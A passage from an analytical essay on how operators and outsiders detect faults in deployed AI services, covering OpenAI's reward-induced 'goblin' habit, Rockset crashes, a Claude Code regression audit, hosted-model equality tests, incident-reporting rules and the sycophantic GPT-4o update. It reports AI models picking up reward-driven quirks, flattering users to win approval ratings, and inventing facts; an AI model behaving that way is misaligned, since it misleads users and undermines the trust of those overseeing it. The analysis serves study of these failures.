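The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions. To compare the two groups, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

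(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. This comparison uses the same idea as disproportionality in drug safety, except that OpenAI knew how many responses each personality had produced and could compare true rates.

Responses with the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of the total, but they mentioned goblins 78 times as often as other responses. This made the overall rate about 2.9 times (1 + 0.025 × 77) what it would have been if Nerdy had been like the rest. Anyone counting goblins would have noticed an increase that large, so dilution was not the obstacle. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have been counting them until November, and the company did not connect them with the personality until GPT-5.4.

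The concentration of the words in the Nerdy personality was also evidence against the explanation that the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, which should have spread the words more evenly across personalities. But the Nerdy instructions alone could have been enough to produce playful metaphors, so the 78-fold difference didn't yet show that anything had gone wrong in training.

OpenAI therefore looked at how it had trained the personality. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used Codex to help compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

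The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of datasets, which OpenAI's account omits. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If the reward had no bias and each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would be in favour about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance. But the researchers picked out this reward because it stood out from the others, and picking the most extreme of many candidates tends to exaggerate the effect.

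### Why retiring the personality was not enough

A third of the mentions came from responses that did not use Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

Suppose the rate rises from 39 to 78 mentions per 10,000 responses with Nerdy, and from 0.5 to 1 without it. The rate with Nerdy is 78 times as high both before and after, so an analyst who watches only the ratio would miss that the rate has doubled in both groups. The ratio shows where a behaviour is concentrated, but the analyst has to compare each group's rate with its earlier rate to see how much more common the behaviour has become.

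A habit that a model learns under one personality can spread to the others, whereas the uncoated Eprex stoppers could harm only patients who used those syringes. OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only to answers produced under the Nerdy instructions. But training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and every personality uses the same weights. The company also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training. A rewarded answer that mentioned goblins could become an example and make the next model more likely to write about them, and some of that model's answers could become examples in turn.

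OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. They would have fallen even if the habit had remained in the model. If everyone who used Nerdy had moved to another personality and got the average rate of the others, total mentions would have dropped by about 66% with no change to the weights. A company that measured only the total might have concluded that it had removed the cause.

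GPT-5.5 provided a test of that conclusion because OpenAI never offered Nerdy with this model. Mentions of the creatures still rose above their level in GPT-5.4. The company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and a search of the training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that seemed to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

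OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, where employees had noticed the habit during testing, it added an instruction to the prompt instead. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt twice instructed the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This created a new difference between configurations. A low count of goblins in Codex would no longer show that the model had lost the habit, since the prompt might only be suppressing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can run the same task both ways and compare the results.

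### One year of crashes

The third investigation concerned Rockset, a database service that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected documents. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a series of crashes there that seemed impossible to explain. The faults were in the software and machines around the model. A crash saves a *core dump*, a snapshot of the program's memory and the processor's state when it stopped, which gave Bronson's engineers an advantage that people investigating bad answers don't have.

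A running program keeps a list in memory, called the *stack*, that records where it should resume when each function finishes. In some of the crashes, the program tried to resume at address zero, where there was no code. In others, the processor's position on the stack was off by eight bytes. Ordinary application code should almost never cause either problem.

The engineers first studied a few core dumps closely. They ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They also ruled out the code that handles exceptions, the errors a program is designed to recover from, because some of the crashes happened where the program used no exceptions. They spent days reconstructing a single crash, then wrongly suspected a bug in the Linux kernel and searched for it.

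The crashes had two causes, and both deductions would have been sound if there had been only one. Suppose that 80% of crashes come from exception handling and 20% from one faulty machine. An engineer who reads five crashes at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one that didn't involve exceptions, and may reject the correct explanation for the rest. The chance that all five come from the faulty machine is about 0.03%, so the engineer will almost certainly reject the faulty machine as an explanation too.

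Most crashes of both kinds also occurred in the same function. That function was always active when an overloaded Rockset machine raised an exception to slow down incoming data, and the faulty machine happened to be of a type that spent most of its processor time there. Dividing the crashes by function would therefore have misleadingly made a single cause look even more likely.

The team had already tried to collect all the cases by searching the logs, but a crash that damages the stack also damages the log's description of the crash. Every search missed real cases and included false ones. So the engineers had ChatGPT write a script that read the processor's state directly from each core dump and labelled the crash as a return to zero, a misplaced stack or something else. They ran it on every core dump from Rockset's live service over the previous year.

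| | Return to address zero | Misplaced stack |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Many clusters and regions | One region |
| When | More often recently, with no clear start | A clear start date |
| Other pattern | All during exception handling | Never on virtual machines that had run for a long time |
| Cause | A bug in the GNU libunwind library | One physical machine that calculated incorrectly |

The misplaced-stack crashes had involved several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. The engineers traced all the crashes to one physical machine, and the crashes ended when they stopped using it. Several weeks of stress tests on that machine never reproduced the fault. If the team had waited to reproduce the fault, the machine would have stayed in service, so the pattern across the whole population was more useful than a laboratory test.

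With those cases removed, every remaining crash had happened during exception handling. The library that moved the program to its recovery code changed the position of the stack just before it finished reading the address where the program should resume. If the operating system interrupted the program between those two steps, it could overwrite the address. The bug had been in the library for more than 18 years.

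The interval between the steps lasted only about 100 trillionths of a second, and the engineers at first thought an interruption during it would be far too rare to matter. Bronson then estimated the rate. Rockset interrupts itself roughly every hundredth of a second of processor time to measure its own use, so each exception has about a 1 in 100 million chance of an interruption at the wrong moment. An overloaded machine can raise 10,000 exceptions a second, so it should crash about once every 10,000 seconds, or nearly nine times in a day of continuous overload. OpenAI was seeing more than a dozen such crashes a day across all its machines, which would take only about a day and a half of overload, added up across the machines.

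This also explains why an old bug appeared so suddenly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had changed the code that runs during each interruption in a way that made it use more memory. The year of records contained no such crashes before that change, and they stayed rare until the load on some machines grew. Together, the change and the heavier load exposed the existing bug, though neither was itself faulty.

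### What the records have to contain

In each of these cases, the engineers needed a record of the relevant difference, but often nobody had kept one in a convenient form.

| Fault | Difference that pointed to the cause | Where the company could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse Codex results | Type of hardware | In its own request records |
| Slow programs under Codex | Variables on the user's computer | Nowhere, until users reported them |
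| Goblins | Personality setting | In its own request records |
| Misplaced-stack crashes | Physical machine | Indirectly, through the virtual machines |
| Crashes at address zero | Exception handling at that moment | In core dumps, but not in a searchable log |

After the crash study, OpenAI added the processor's state to the ordinary log, so engineers can now recognise a faulty machine without opening a core dump. It also began reusing virtual machines instead of replacing them, which makes it easier to notice repeated failures on the same machine.

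Environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so a company should not simply upload them from users' computers with each complaint. It could record only whether a given variable is set, but its engineers would have to guess in advance which variables might matter. Fitch proposes a command that displays the settings Codex passes to other programs. Users could compare these with their own and decide what to send to support. He also suggests an automatic test to check that programs started by Codex inherit the variables they should, which would have caught this fault on any machine.

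Consistent labels matter as much as complete records. Suppose 100 crashes of one kind all occur in one of ten equally busy regions. A log search finds 60 of them, along with 60 unrelated crashes spread evenly over the ten regions. The engineer sees 66 of 120 crashes in the affected region and 54 elsewhere, and may conclude, as Bronson's team did, that the problem isn't confined to one place. A script that reads the same few values from every core dump avoids this mislabeling. Most complaints about an AI model's answers have no such values to read, but the goblins were unusually easy to label because a computer can count a word.

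The company also needs to know about the users who had no trouble. Nerdy's 66.7% share of the mentions was striking only because Nerdy produced 2.5% of the responses. If it had produced two thirds of them, that share would have been expected. In the crash study, the absence of misplaced-stack crashes on long-running virtual machines was a clue only because such machines existed and were doing similar work.

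The comparison group also has to be free of the fault, and one month's records aren't always enough to establish that. In the goblin case, comparison with the other personalities pointed to Nerdy but couldn't measure the habit, because those personalities had it too. OpenAI needed an older model for that, and even GPT-5.1 may have been too recent, since the company thinks the habit could have started earlier.

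## What can users, researchers and regulators detect from outside?

OpenAI traced the causes of its goblins and crashes using records that outsiders don't have. Suppose a Claude Code user finds that the model has become forgetful and asks another user, who replies that it works fine. If the fault affects 2% of users, a randomly chosen user has a 98% chance of being unaffected, so that reply was likely whether or not the fault is real. Someone who thought the fault 50% likely should lower that to 49.5% after one such reply, and only to about 45% after ten. A report from a second user who can reproduce the fault is much stronger evidence.

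Some changes reach only a small share of users. In spring 2026, Anthropic's head of growth said a change that had upset customers was a test on around 2% of new sign-ups, according to Fortune. Users can look up some of their own configuration. For example, a command listed in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) displays the installed version of Claude Code. They can't look up which experiments Anthropic has included them in or which chips process their requests.

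### The audit of Claude Code logs

In early April 2026, a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page used thousands of saved sessions to argue that the product had got worse. InfoQ calls the complaint an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that a LinkedIn post connected her to the account that filed it.

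The logs seem to have come from someone else. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which names the person behind it as "Ben". A commenter who said he wrote the analysis also linked to benvanik's files. The audit therefore probably covers one developer's work, not a sample of AMD's engineers.

Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis at his request. It covered 6,852 session files from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

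| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The logs also contained 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning, but in March Anthropic began to hide their text. Each block still had a signature, and in the 7,146 blocks with visible text, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971. From the signatures, benvanik estimated that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. He blamed the decline in quality on the shorter reasoning, which he thought Anthropic was concealing.

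Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the change only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. *Issue* preserves his reply, in which he named two other changes that could have reduced the reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default, so the model decided how long to reason. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort.

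The logs support Cherny on the hiding, because the number of files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic hid any reasoning. The drop also came before 4 March, when the earliest of the three faults in Anthropic's postmortem began. Either the new model and adaptive thinking changed Claude's behaviour in a way that Anthropic did not count as a fault, or the developer's own work had changed. The baseline for reasoning length ended on 8 February, the day before the date Cherny gave, so an older model may have produced much of the reasoning it measured.

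benvanik could have used the same files for a better comparison, between hidden and visible blocks from the same day, because Anthropic hid the reasoning gradually. It was hidden in 1.5% of blocks on 5 March, 58.4% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. If the hidden blocks contained less reasoning, they should have had shorter signatures than the visible blocks from the same day. benvanik instead compared earlier weeks with later ones, which mixes the effect of hiding the reasoning with the effects of everything else that changed.

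His own use of Claude changed a lot. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The February logs also look incomplete, because they contain 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and every prompt needs at least one request. That makes the reported 80-fold rise in requests from February to March unreliable. The percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. Even 1,160 edits would be more than enough to distinguish 6% from 34% if they were independent, but they might not be, since they may have come from only a few sessions.

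Another of his measures came from a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and made Claude keep working. It fired 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase after Claude had used it in an incident, and he did not say when he first installed the script. A script that isn't running records zero whatever the model does, as Anthropic's classifiers did for its contractors. The count is also slightly off, since the figures by category add up to 149 and those by day to 176.

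Even the visible reasoning was a summary of what the model had produced, according to McCanna, a blogger who examined the local files. Shorter text could therefore partly reflect shorter summaries rather than less reasoning.

The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently in one developer's work, and the change was large enough to justify his complaint. They are weak evidence of the cause, and they can't show how many other people had the same problem. Several heavy users in the discussion had noticed no change, which some attributed to planning their work in small steps. One user got the old quality back by raising the effort setting and turning off adaptive thinking, but the developer wrote that he had already tried both without success.

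Other users then gave Cherny the identifiers of five sessions they had submitted as feedback. About five hours after his first reply, he reported, posting as bcherny, that he had read all five and checked their settings in Anthropic's records. Every request was set to high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and he suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little. The identifiers let him rule out the lower default, which was not possible from the 6,852 files on the developer's computer, but five sessions are too few to show how common the problem was.

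### Testing a model by its answers

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing work by repeating the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from a hosted model with a sample from a reference copy to test whether both could have come from the same distribution.

Suppose the reference model answers a certain question "yes" 70% of the time and the hosted one does so 50% of the time. Give two answers a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the reference match with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two from the host match with a probability of 0.50, and so do one from each. The test adds the similarity within each group and subtracts twice the similarity between them:

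0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

This quantity, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, is zero if the two models give each answer with the same probability. In real samples it varies by chance, so the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates it each time. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level. For longer answers, the tester can measure similarity by counting the positions where two texts have the same character.

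In this example, the tester needs about 90 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detection, by the formula for comparing two proportions. But if the host uses the wrong model for only a tenth of requests, its share of "yes" answers is 68%, and the tester needs about 8,400 answers from each model. Dilution makes detection harder for outsiders, as it does for operators. In practice, testers combine many prompts, which provides more evidence than a single yes-or-no question.

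Hosts of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes give different answers from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those from the weights Meta had released. Some differences are harmless. A host may use other chips, or save money by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, which can lower quality a little or a lot. The test detects only that the answers differ, so someone still has to find out whether they are worse.

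Testers who have their own copy of the model can do better than comparing answers directly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the host among answers from the genuine model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks reveals a difference. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use the genuine model to score how likely each of the host's answers is, then check for an excess of very unlikely ones. This works well for partial substitution because a few such answers can stand out even when the average barely changes. They detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents, and kept false alarms within their limit on all 26 honest services they tested.

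Resellers are another source of differences. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. On one such service, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed from the official models' on a mathematics and a science benchmark. The paper cautions that matching the official models' answers in this test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

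Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a copy of Claude or GPT-6 to use as a reference, but outsiders can compare a closed model's current behaviour with its past behaviour. If an API returns scores for possible next words, the method of Chauvin and colleagues can track those scores over time using single-token requests. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to test, without a reference model, whether an API delivers the reasoning effort that a customer has paid for. Claude Code's users had a similar question in April.

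These tests cover only the route that the tester's requests took. If a fault depends on the account and affects 5% of accounts, a tester with one account has a 95% chance of missing it, even with a million requests. The tester would need 59 accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected account. A tester in one region also can't detect a fault confined to another.

What outside tests can detect also depends on the client they use. Tests of Anthropic's API would have found none of the three faults of spring 2026, because these were in Claude Code and related products. One commenter in the April discussion pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code that showed no problem. A tracker would miss the idle-session bug if it started a new session for each task. Volunteers with different plans, apps and countries could cover far more configurations than a single laboratory if they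 all ran the same prompts and recorded their settings.

### What incident reports ask for

Regulators depend mainly on what companies tell them. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in medical devices or recruitment, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), lists deaths, harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, so an AI coding assistant that kept losing track of earlier work for a month would probably not qualify.

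Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but so far it covers few systems because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission published a reporting form for them in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

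California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, including some losses of control over a model. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting a wider range of problems, which they call flaws. Both companies and outside researchers could file it. For decades, American medical device manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries.

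| Report | Status | Configuration details requested |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Draft form | Model, serial, batch and catalogue numbers, software and firmware versions |
| California, SB 53 | In force | None, apart from whether the incident involved the developer's internal use |
| Flaw report of Longpre and colleagues | Proposal | System version, session identifier, versions of other software and hardware involved |
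| US medical devices | In force | Model, serial, lot and catalogue numbers, unique device identifier |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a voluntary framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, with 29 criteria covering the harm, the people affected, the model and its task. The European Commission (2025) aims to align its monitoring with this framework where possible, so that authorities can compare reports across borders.

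The EU's draft form seems to be adapted from one for physical products, since it asks when the "manufacturer" became aware of the incident. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a medicine's batch number. Two people could both have version 2.1.100 of Claude Code but different system prompts, chips and experiment groups. The form has no fields for these details. A provider could include them in the free-text description, but an authority with hundreds of reports would struggle to sort the reports by details that only some providers mention.

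The form also has a field for the number of users affected. A provider can estimate this number only if it has recorded who had the faulty configuration, so this field may give providers more reason to keep good records than the serial number does.

A regulator can ask for more information after receiving a report. The 2026 amendments allow the EU's AI Office to order companies under its direct supervision to explain their systems and to keep any data the office needs for an assessment. These powers help only if the company logged the user's configuration and has not yet deleted the log.

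### Would a configuration code help?

An operator could label every response with a short code that identifies the configuration behind it. Users could copy the code into a complaint, a social media post or a report to a regulator without understanding it. OpenAI introduced a similar code for developers in November 2023, a "system fingerprint" in API replies that changes when the company alters its server configuration.

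| Form of the code | What outsiders could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random number for each response | Nothing without the operator's help | Outsiders must trust the operator to investigate |
| One code for the whole configuration | Group complaints from identical configurations | Any small difference produces a new code |
| A separate code for each part, such as the app, prompt or chip | Group complaints by each part | Rare combinations may identify a person |

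Separate codes would be the most informative. Suppose one type of chip serves 10% of requests, and a fault there triples the rate of complaints. That chip's share of complaints rises to 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 25%, so 200 public complaints would include about 50 from that chip instead of 20. If the operator published each chip's share of traffic, anyone could notice this, even if the code were only "chip B". Without those shares, outsiders could still use the drug safety method to check whether one kind of complaint, such as stray Thai characters, is unusually common among chip B's complaints.

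Privacy is the most serious objection to making the codes public. If only a few people share a configuration, someone who posted the full code under a pseudonym might be recognisable from another post with the same code. The operator could show a part's code only when, say, 10,000 other people share the same combination. That would hide the codes for the rarest configurations, where faults are hardest to notice, so users with those configurations would need to send the operator a random number instead.

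A random session identifier raises its own privacy question. When Cherny looked up the five sessions, one reader asked whether Anthropic's staff could see the text of any session from its identifier. Another thought that submitting feedback made an exception to the company's promises to business customers. An operator can look up a session's configuration without opening the conversation, so it could give most of its investigators access only to configurations.

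Companies might also object that codes would reveal trade secrets. A rival could open many accounts, sort them by code and work out which features the company was testing. Meaningless labels would slow this down but not prevent it. The objection is weaker for reports to a regulator, which can keep them confidential. Security is a better reason for secrecy. An attacker could use a code for safeguards to find accounts with weaker filters, so details of safeguards belong in the operator's own records.

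Visible codes could also bias experiments, because users would know which version they had. The random number again seems better during an A/B test, since the operator can look up a user's group without the user knowing it.

The code's design can largely account for how quickly configurations change. The code has to be attached to each response rather than to the account, because a router or a classifier can switch the model in the middle of a conversation. The operator must also keep a record of what each old code meant. This is practical for prompts and app versions, which stay the same for many responses, but not for momentary conditions such as the batch size.

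The faults of 2025 and 2026 suggest how useful such codes could be. A code for the group of servers would probably have exposed Anthropic's misrouted requests within days, since the people who complained would have shared an unusual code. A code for the prompt would have shown the day the length limit of April 2026 began, even though everyone with an affected model had the limit, which left no unaffected group for comparison. It would have been little help with the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because a session that had been idle for an hour could have had the same code as one that had not. It also would not have exposed the slow programs under Codex, which depended on settings that OpenAI's servers never received.

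## Would fewer versions make incidents easier to detect?

An operator could make incidents easier to detect by running as few versions as possible. If everyone has the same version, a fault reaches everyone and isn't diluted by traffic from unaffected versions, so the operator can detect it by grading far fewer responses. The operator also doesn't have to search thousands of slices, and employees see what customers see. OpenAI took this approach with Codex when it removed feature flags and moved its staff to the customers' setup.

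Another answer is to accept the differences and record them, since an operator can't remove them all. OpenAI found that Codex users were connecting more and more outside tools to the agent, and could only recommend that they keep their setups simple. Recorded differences also let engineers make comparisons, as they did with the goblins. To keep making them after a change has reached nearly everyone, the operator can use a *holdback*, a random group of users who stay on the old version for some weeks. In a product with 500 million weekly users, a 1% holdback contains 5 million people. About half that number would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 79.9% in the share of users who return the next month.

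The number of versions may also matter much less than what the operator measures. On 16 June 2026, requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the failure rate reached about 10%. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the company announced an investigation six minutes later. The routing fault of 2025 affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and Anthropic took four more days to deploy a fix. The failed requests of 2026 produced error codes, while the misrouted ones only produced worse answers. The two faults also differed in severity, but the routing fault was no easier to find despite affecting a larger share of requests.

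### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update is a useful test of these answers because it went to a small group first and then to everyone. OpenAI began the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the third or fourth day, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

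The earlier A/B test had raised no concerns. The Decoder article *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the version, called "HH" internally, was the favourite in the tests because users returned more often.

This sequence somewhat supports having fewer versions. A model that had seemed popular with a small test group caused a public backlash within days of reaching everyone. Once all users had it, anyone who posted an absurdly flattering answer could find others with the same experience. During the A/B test, a user's friend who tried the same question would probably have had the old model and seen nothing odd. But OpenAI was judging the test by ratings and usage, so it might have missed the problem even with a much larger test group.

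Some evidence also counts against uniformity. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had its own problems with sycophancy. If so, ChatGPT's users had been getting a milder form of the fault for at least nearly four weeks, and OpenAI had not acted even though the fault was widespread.

Better records would have made little difference to the decision to launch. OpenAI knew which users had the new model and had a proper control group, but it compared the groups on the wrong measures. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings. A model trained partly on users' approval will tend to score well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

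A longer holdback might have helped, since OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If people tire of flattery, users with the new model would eventually have become less satisfied than users without it. But if flattery keeps people coming back for months, a longer holdback judged by return visits would have given OpenAI more evidence for the same mistake.

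The strongest case is for better measures. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked it. Suppose staff had written conversations in which a user proposes a foolish plan, and the old model endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 20%. About 200 conversations with each model would have given staff an 80% chance of detecting the difference before any customer used the update.

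OpenAI also chose not to act on a warning. It writes that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt that the model was slightly off. But The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than the testers, which Willison considered its biggest mistake.

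The company has since promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how often blocking a launch will be the right decision. They know of one launch where the testers' doubts proved justified, but they don't know about any updates that felt slightly off to someone and then caused no trouble.

Some of OpenAI's other remedies created more versions. It planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities, because one default could not suit 500 million people. One of the personalities it went on to offer, Nerdy, later made ChatGPT mention goblins frequently.

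### CrowdStrike's uniform update

The best-known argument against uniformity comes from outside AI services. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside its customers' operating systems. The company updates the program, called the sensor, and separately sends out frequent files of rules for recognising new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released a rules file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

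CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a type of rule that was defined with 21 inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm in the company's tests or in its first four sets of these rules, because they all accepted any value for the last input and the sensor therefore never tried to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value for that input. The sensor tried to read it, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

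The crashes caused by CrowdStrike's update appeared everywhere at once, so nobody needed statistics to detect them. But quick detection did little for customers who had already received the update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. The number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its earlier level only by 29 July. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 10,000 computers first and waited an hour, the crashes would have been just as obvious, and at most 10,000 devices would have needed repair.

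CrowdStrike already released the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the rules file, which went to all online Windows computers with sensor version 7.11 or later. A hospital that kept its most important machines on an older sensor could therefore lose them along with the rest.

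A fault can be easy to detect even when it reaches only a small share of users. The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the fault was still obvious because crashes are normally rare and users can't overlook them. Its severity explains the quick detection better than its reach does, though its reach explains most of the damage.

CrowdStrike later changed its rollouts in ways that increased the number of versions in use. New rules now go first to a small group, called a canary, and then to a series of larger groups, called rings, with a waiting period after each to collect data. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, described this system to a US congressional committee, as reported in SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes*. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also set different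 schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or keep a machine on one version of the rules. A dashboard shows when each machine last received an update, so the company and its customers have a record of the differences between machines.

Deployment rings would not have revealed the mismatch any earlier. The mismatch had been in the sensor since February 2024, and the first four sets of rules would have passed through every ring without trouble. CrowdStrike dealt with that problem by adding tests that require a particular value in each field, which improved its testing without changing the number of versions.

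Staging also delays rules that are meant to catch new attacks quickly, and computers in the last ring wait longest for them. An AI company faces the same tradeoff when it updates a safeguard because people have found a way around the old one.

### Staff on the public version, customers in stages

Anthropic's remedies of April 2026 seem to conflict with each other. They include having more staff use the public build of Claude Code, but they also include gradual rollouts, which leave no single public configuration for staff to use.

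The effect of a gradual rollout on detection depends on the size of the rollout. Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that there are a million sessions a day and the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning affects 2% of them. Suppose also that one faulty session in 1,000 leads to a complaint of forgetfulness, and that such complaints normally come from one session in 10,000. The operator collects complaints for a week and tests for a difference at the 5% level.

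| Sessions with the new version | Compared with | Complaints with the new version | Complaints expected without the bug | Faulty sessions | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | The other 95% | 42 | 35 | 7,000 | 21% |
| 50% | The other 50% | 420 | 350 | 70,000 | 71% |
| 100% | The week before | 840 | 700 | 140,000 | 95% |

The small stage protects customers best but would probably miss the bug. The full release looks best for detection only if complaints would otherwise have stayed level. If complaints normally rise or fall by a fifth from week to week, the operator can't distinguish the bug's effect from that variation. The half-and-half split avoids this problem because it compares two groups over the same week.

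To detect a subtle fault, an operator needs a small rollout stage to catch crashes, followed by a large one that lasts long enough for a proper comparison. If the operator moves quickly from 5% of users to everyone, it has only weak evidence from the small stage and no control group left on the old version.

Moving staff to the public version is compatible with this if employees differ from customers only in the change under test. For example, an operator can give the new version to half of its employees and only 5% of its customers, if their accounts are otherwise the same and it records who has which version. Anthropic's message-queuing experiment, which included only staff, did not meet that condition.

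Even when staff use the same build as customers, they can miss faults because users' computers and habits differ. OpenAI's Codex findings did not include the fault that slowed some users' programs, although all the company's staff were using the customers' setup by then.

Anthropic also reserved its gradual rollouts for changes that could "trade off against intelligence". The lower default effort and the length limit would qualify. The change that deleted Claude's reasoning might not, because Anthropic meant it to save time and money when a user returned to an old session and expected no loss of quality. A rule that relies on engineers to recognise risky changes protects least against bugs they don't expect.

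### How long detection took

The table compares the disclosed cases by how widely each fault spread and how soon someone noticed it. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes the outage in the last row.

| Case | Share affected | Start | First recognition | Cause found | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | ChatGPT's users generally | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Early assessment by 2 May | Some testers beforehand, then users and OpenAI |
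| Filters off for contractors | About 50,000 people | May 2025 | Probably April 2026 | Probably April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Grok's posts on X | The public account | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | Within days | Users |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at worst | 5 August 2025 | Complaints in early August | By 4 September | Users |
| Codex changing language | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published | By October 2025 | By 31 October | Users |
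| Slow programs under Codex | Not published | About 1 October 2025 | By 8 January 2026 | By 8 January | Users |
| Goblins | 2.5% of responses had two thirds of mentions | By November 2025 | November 2025 | By April 2026 | Users and a researcher |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Not published | 26 March 2026 | Unclear, as complaints had begun earlier | By 10 April | Users |
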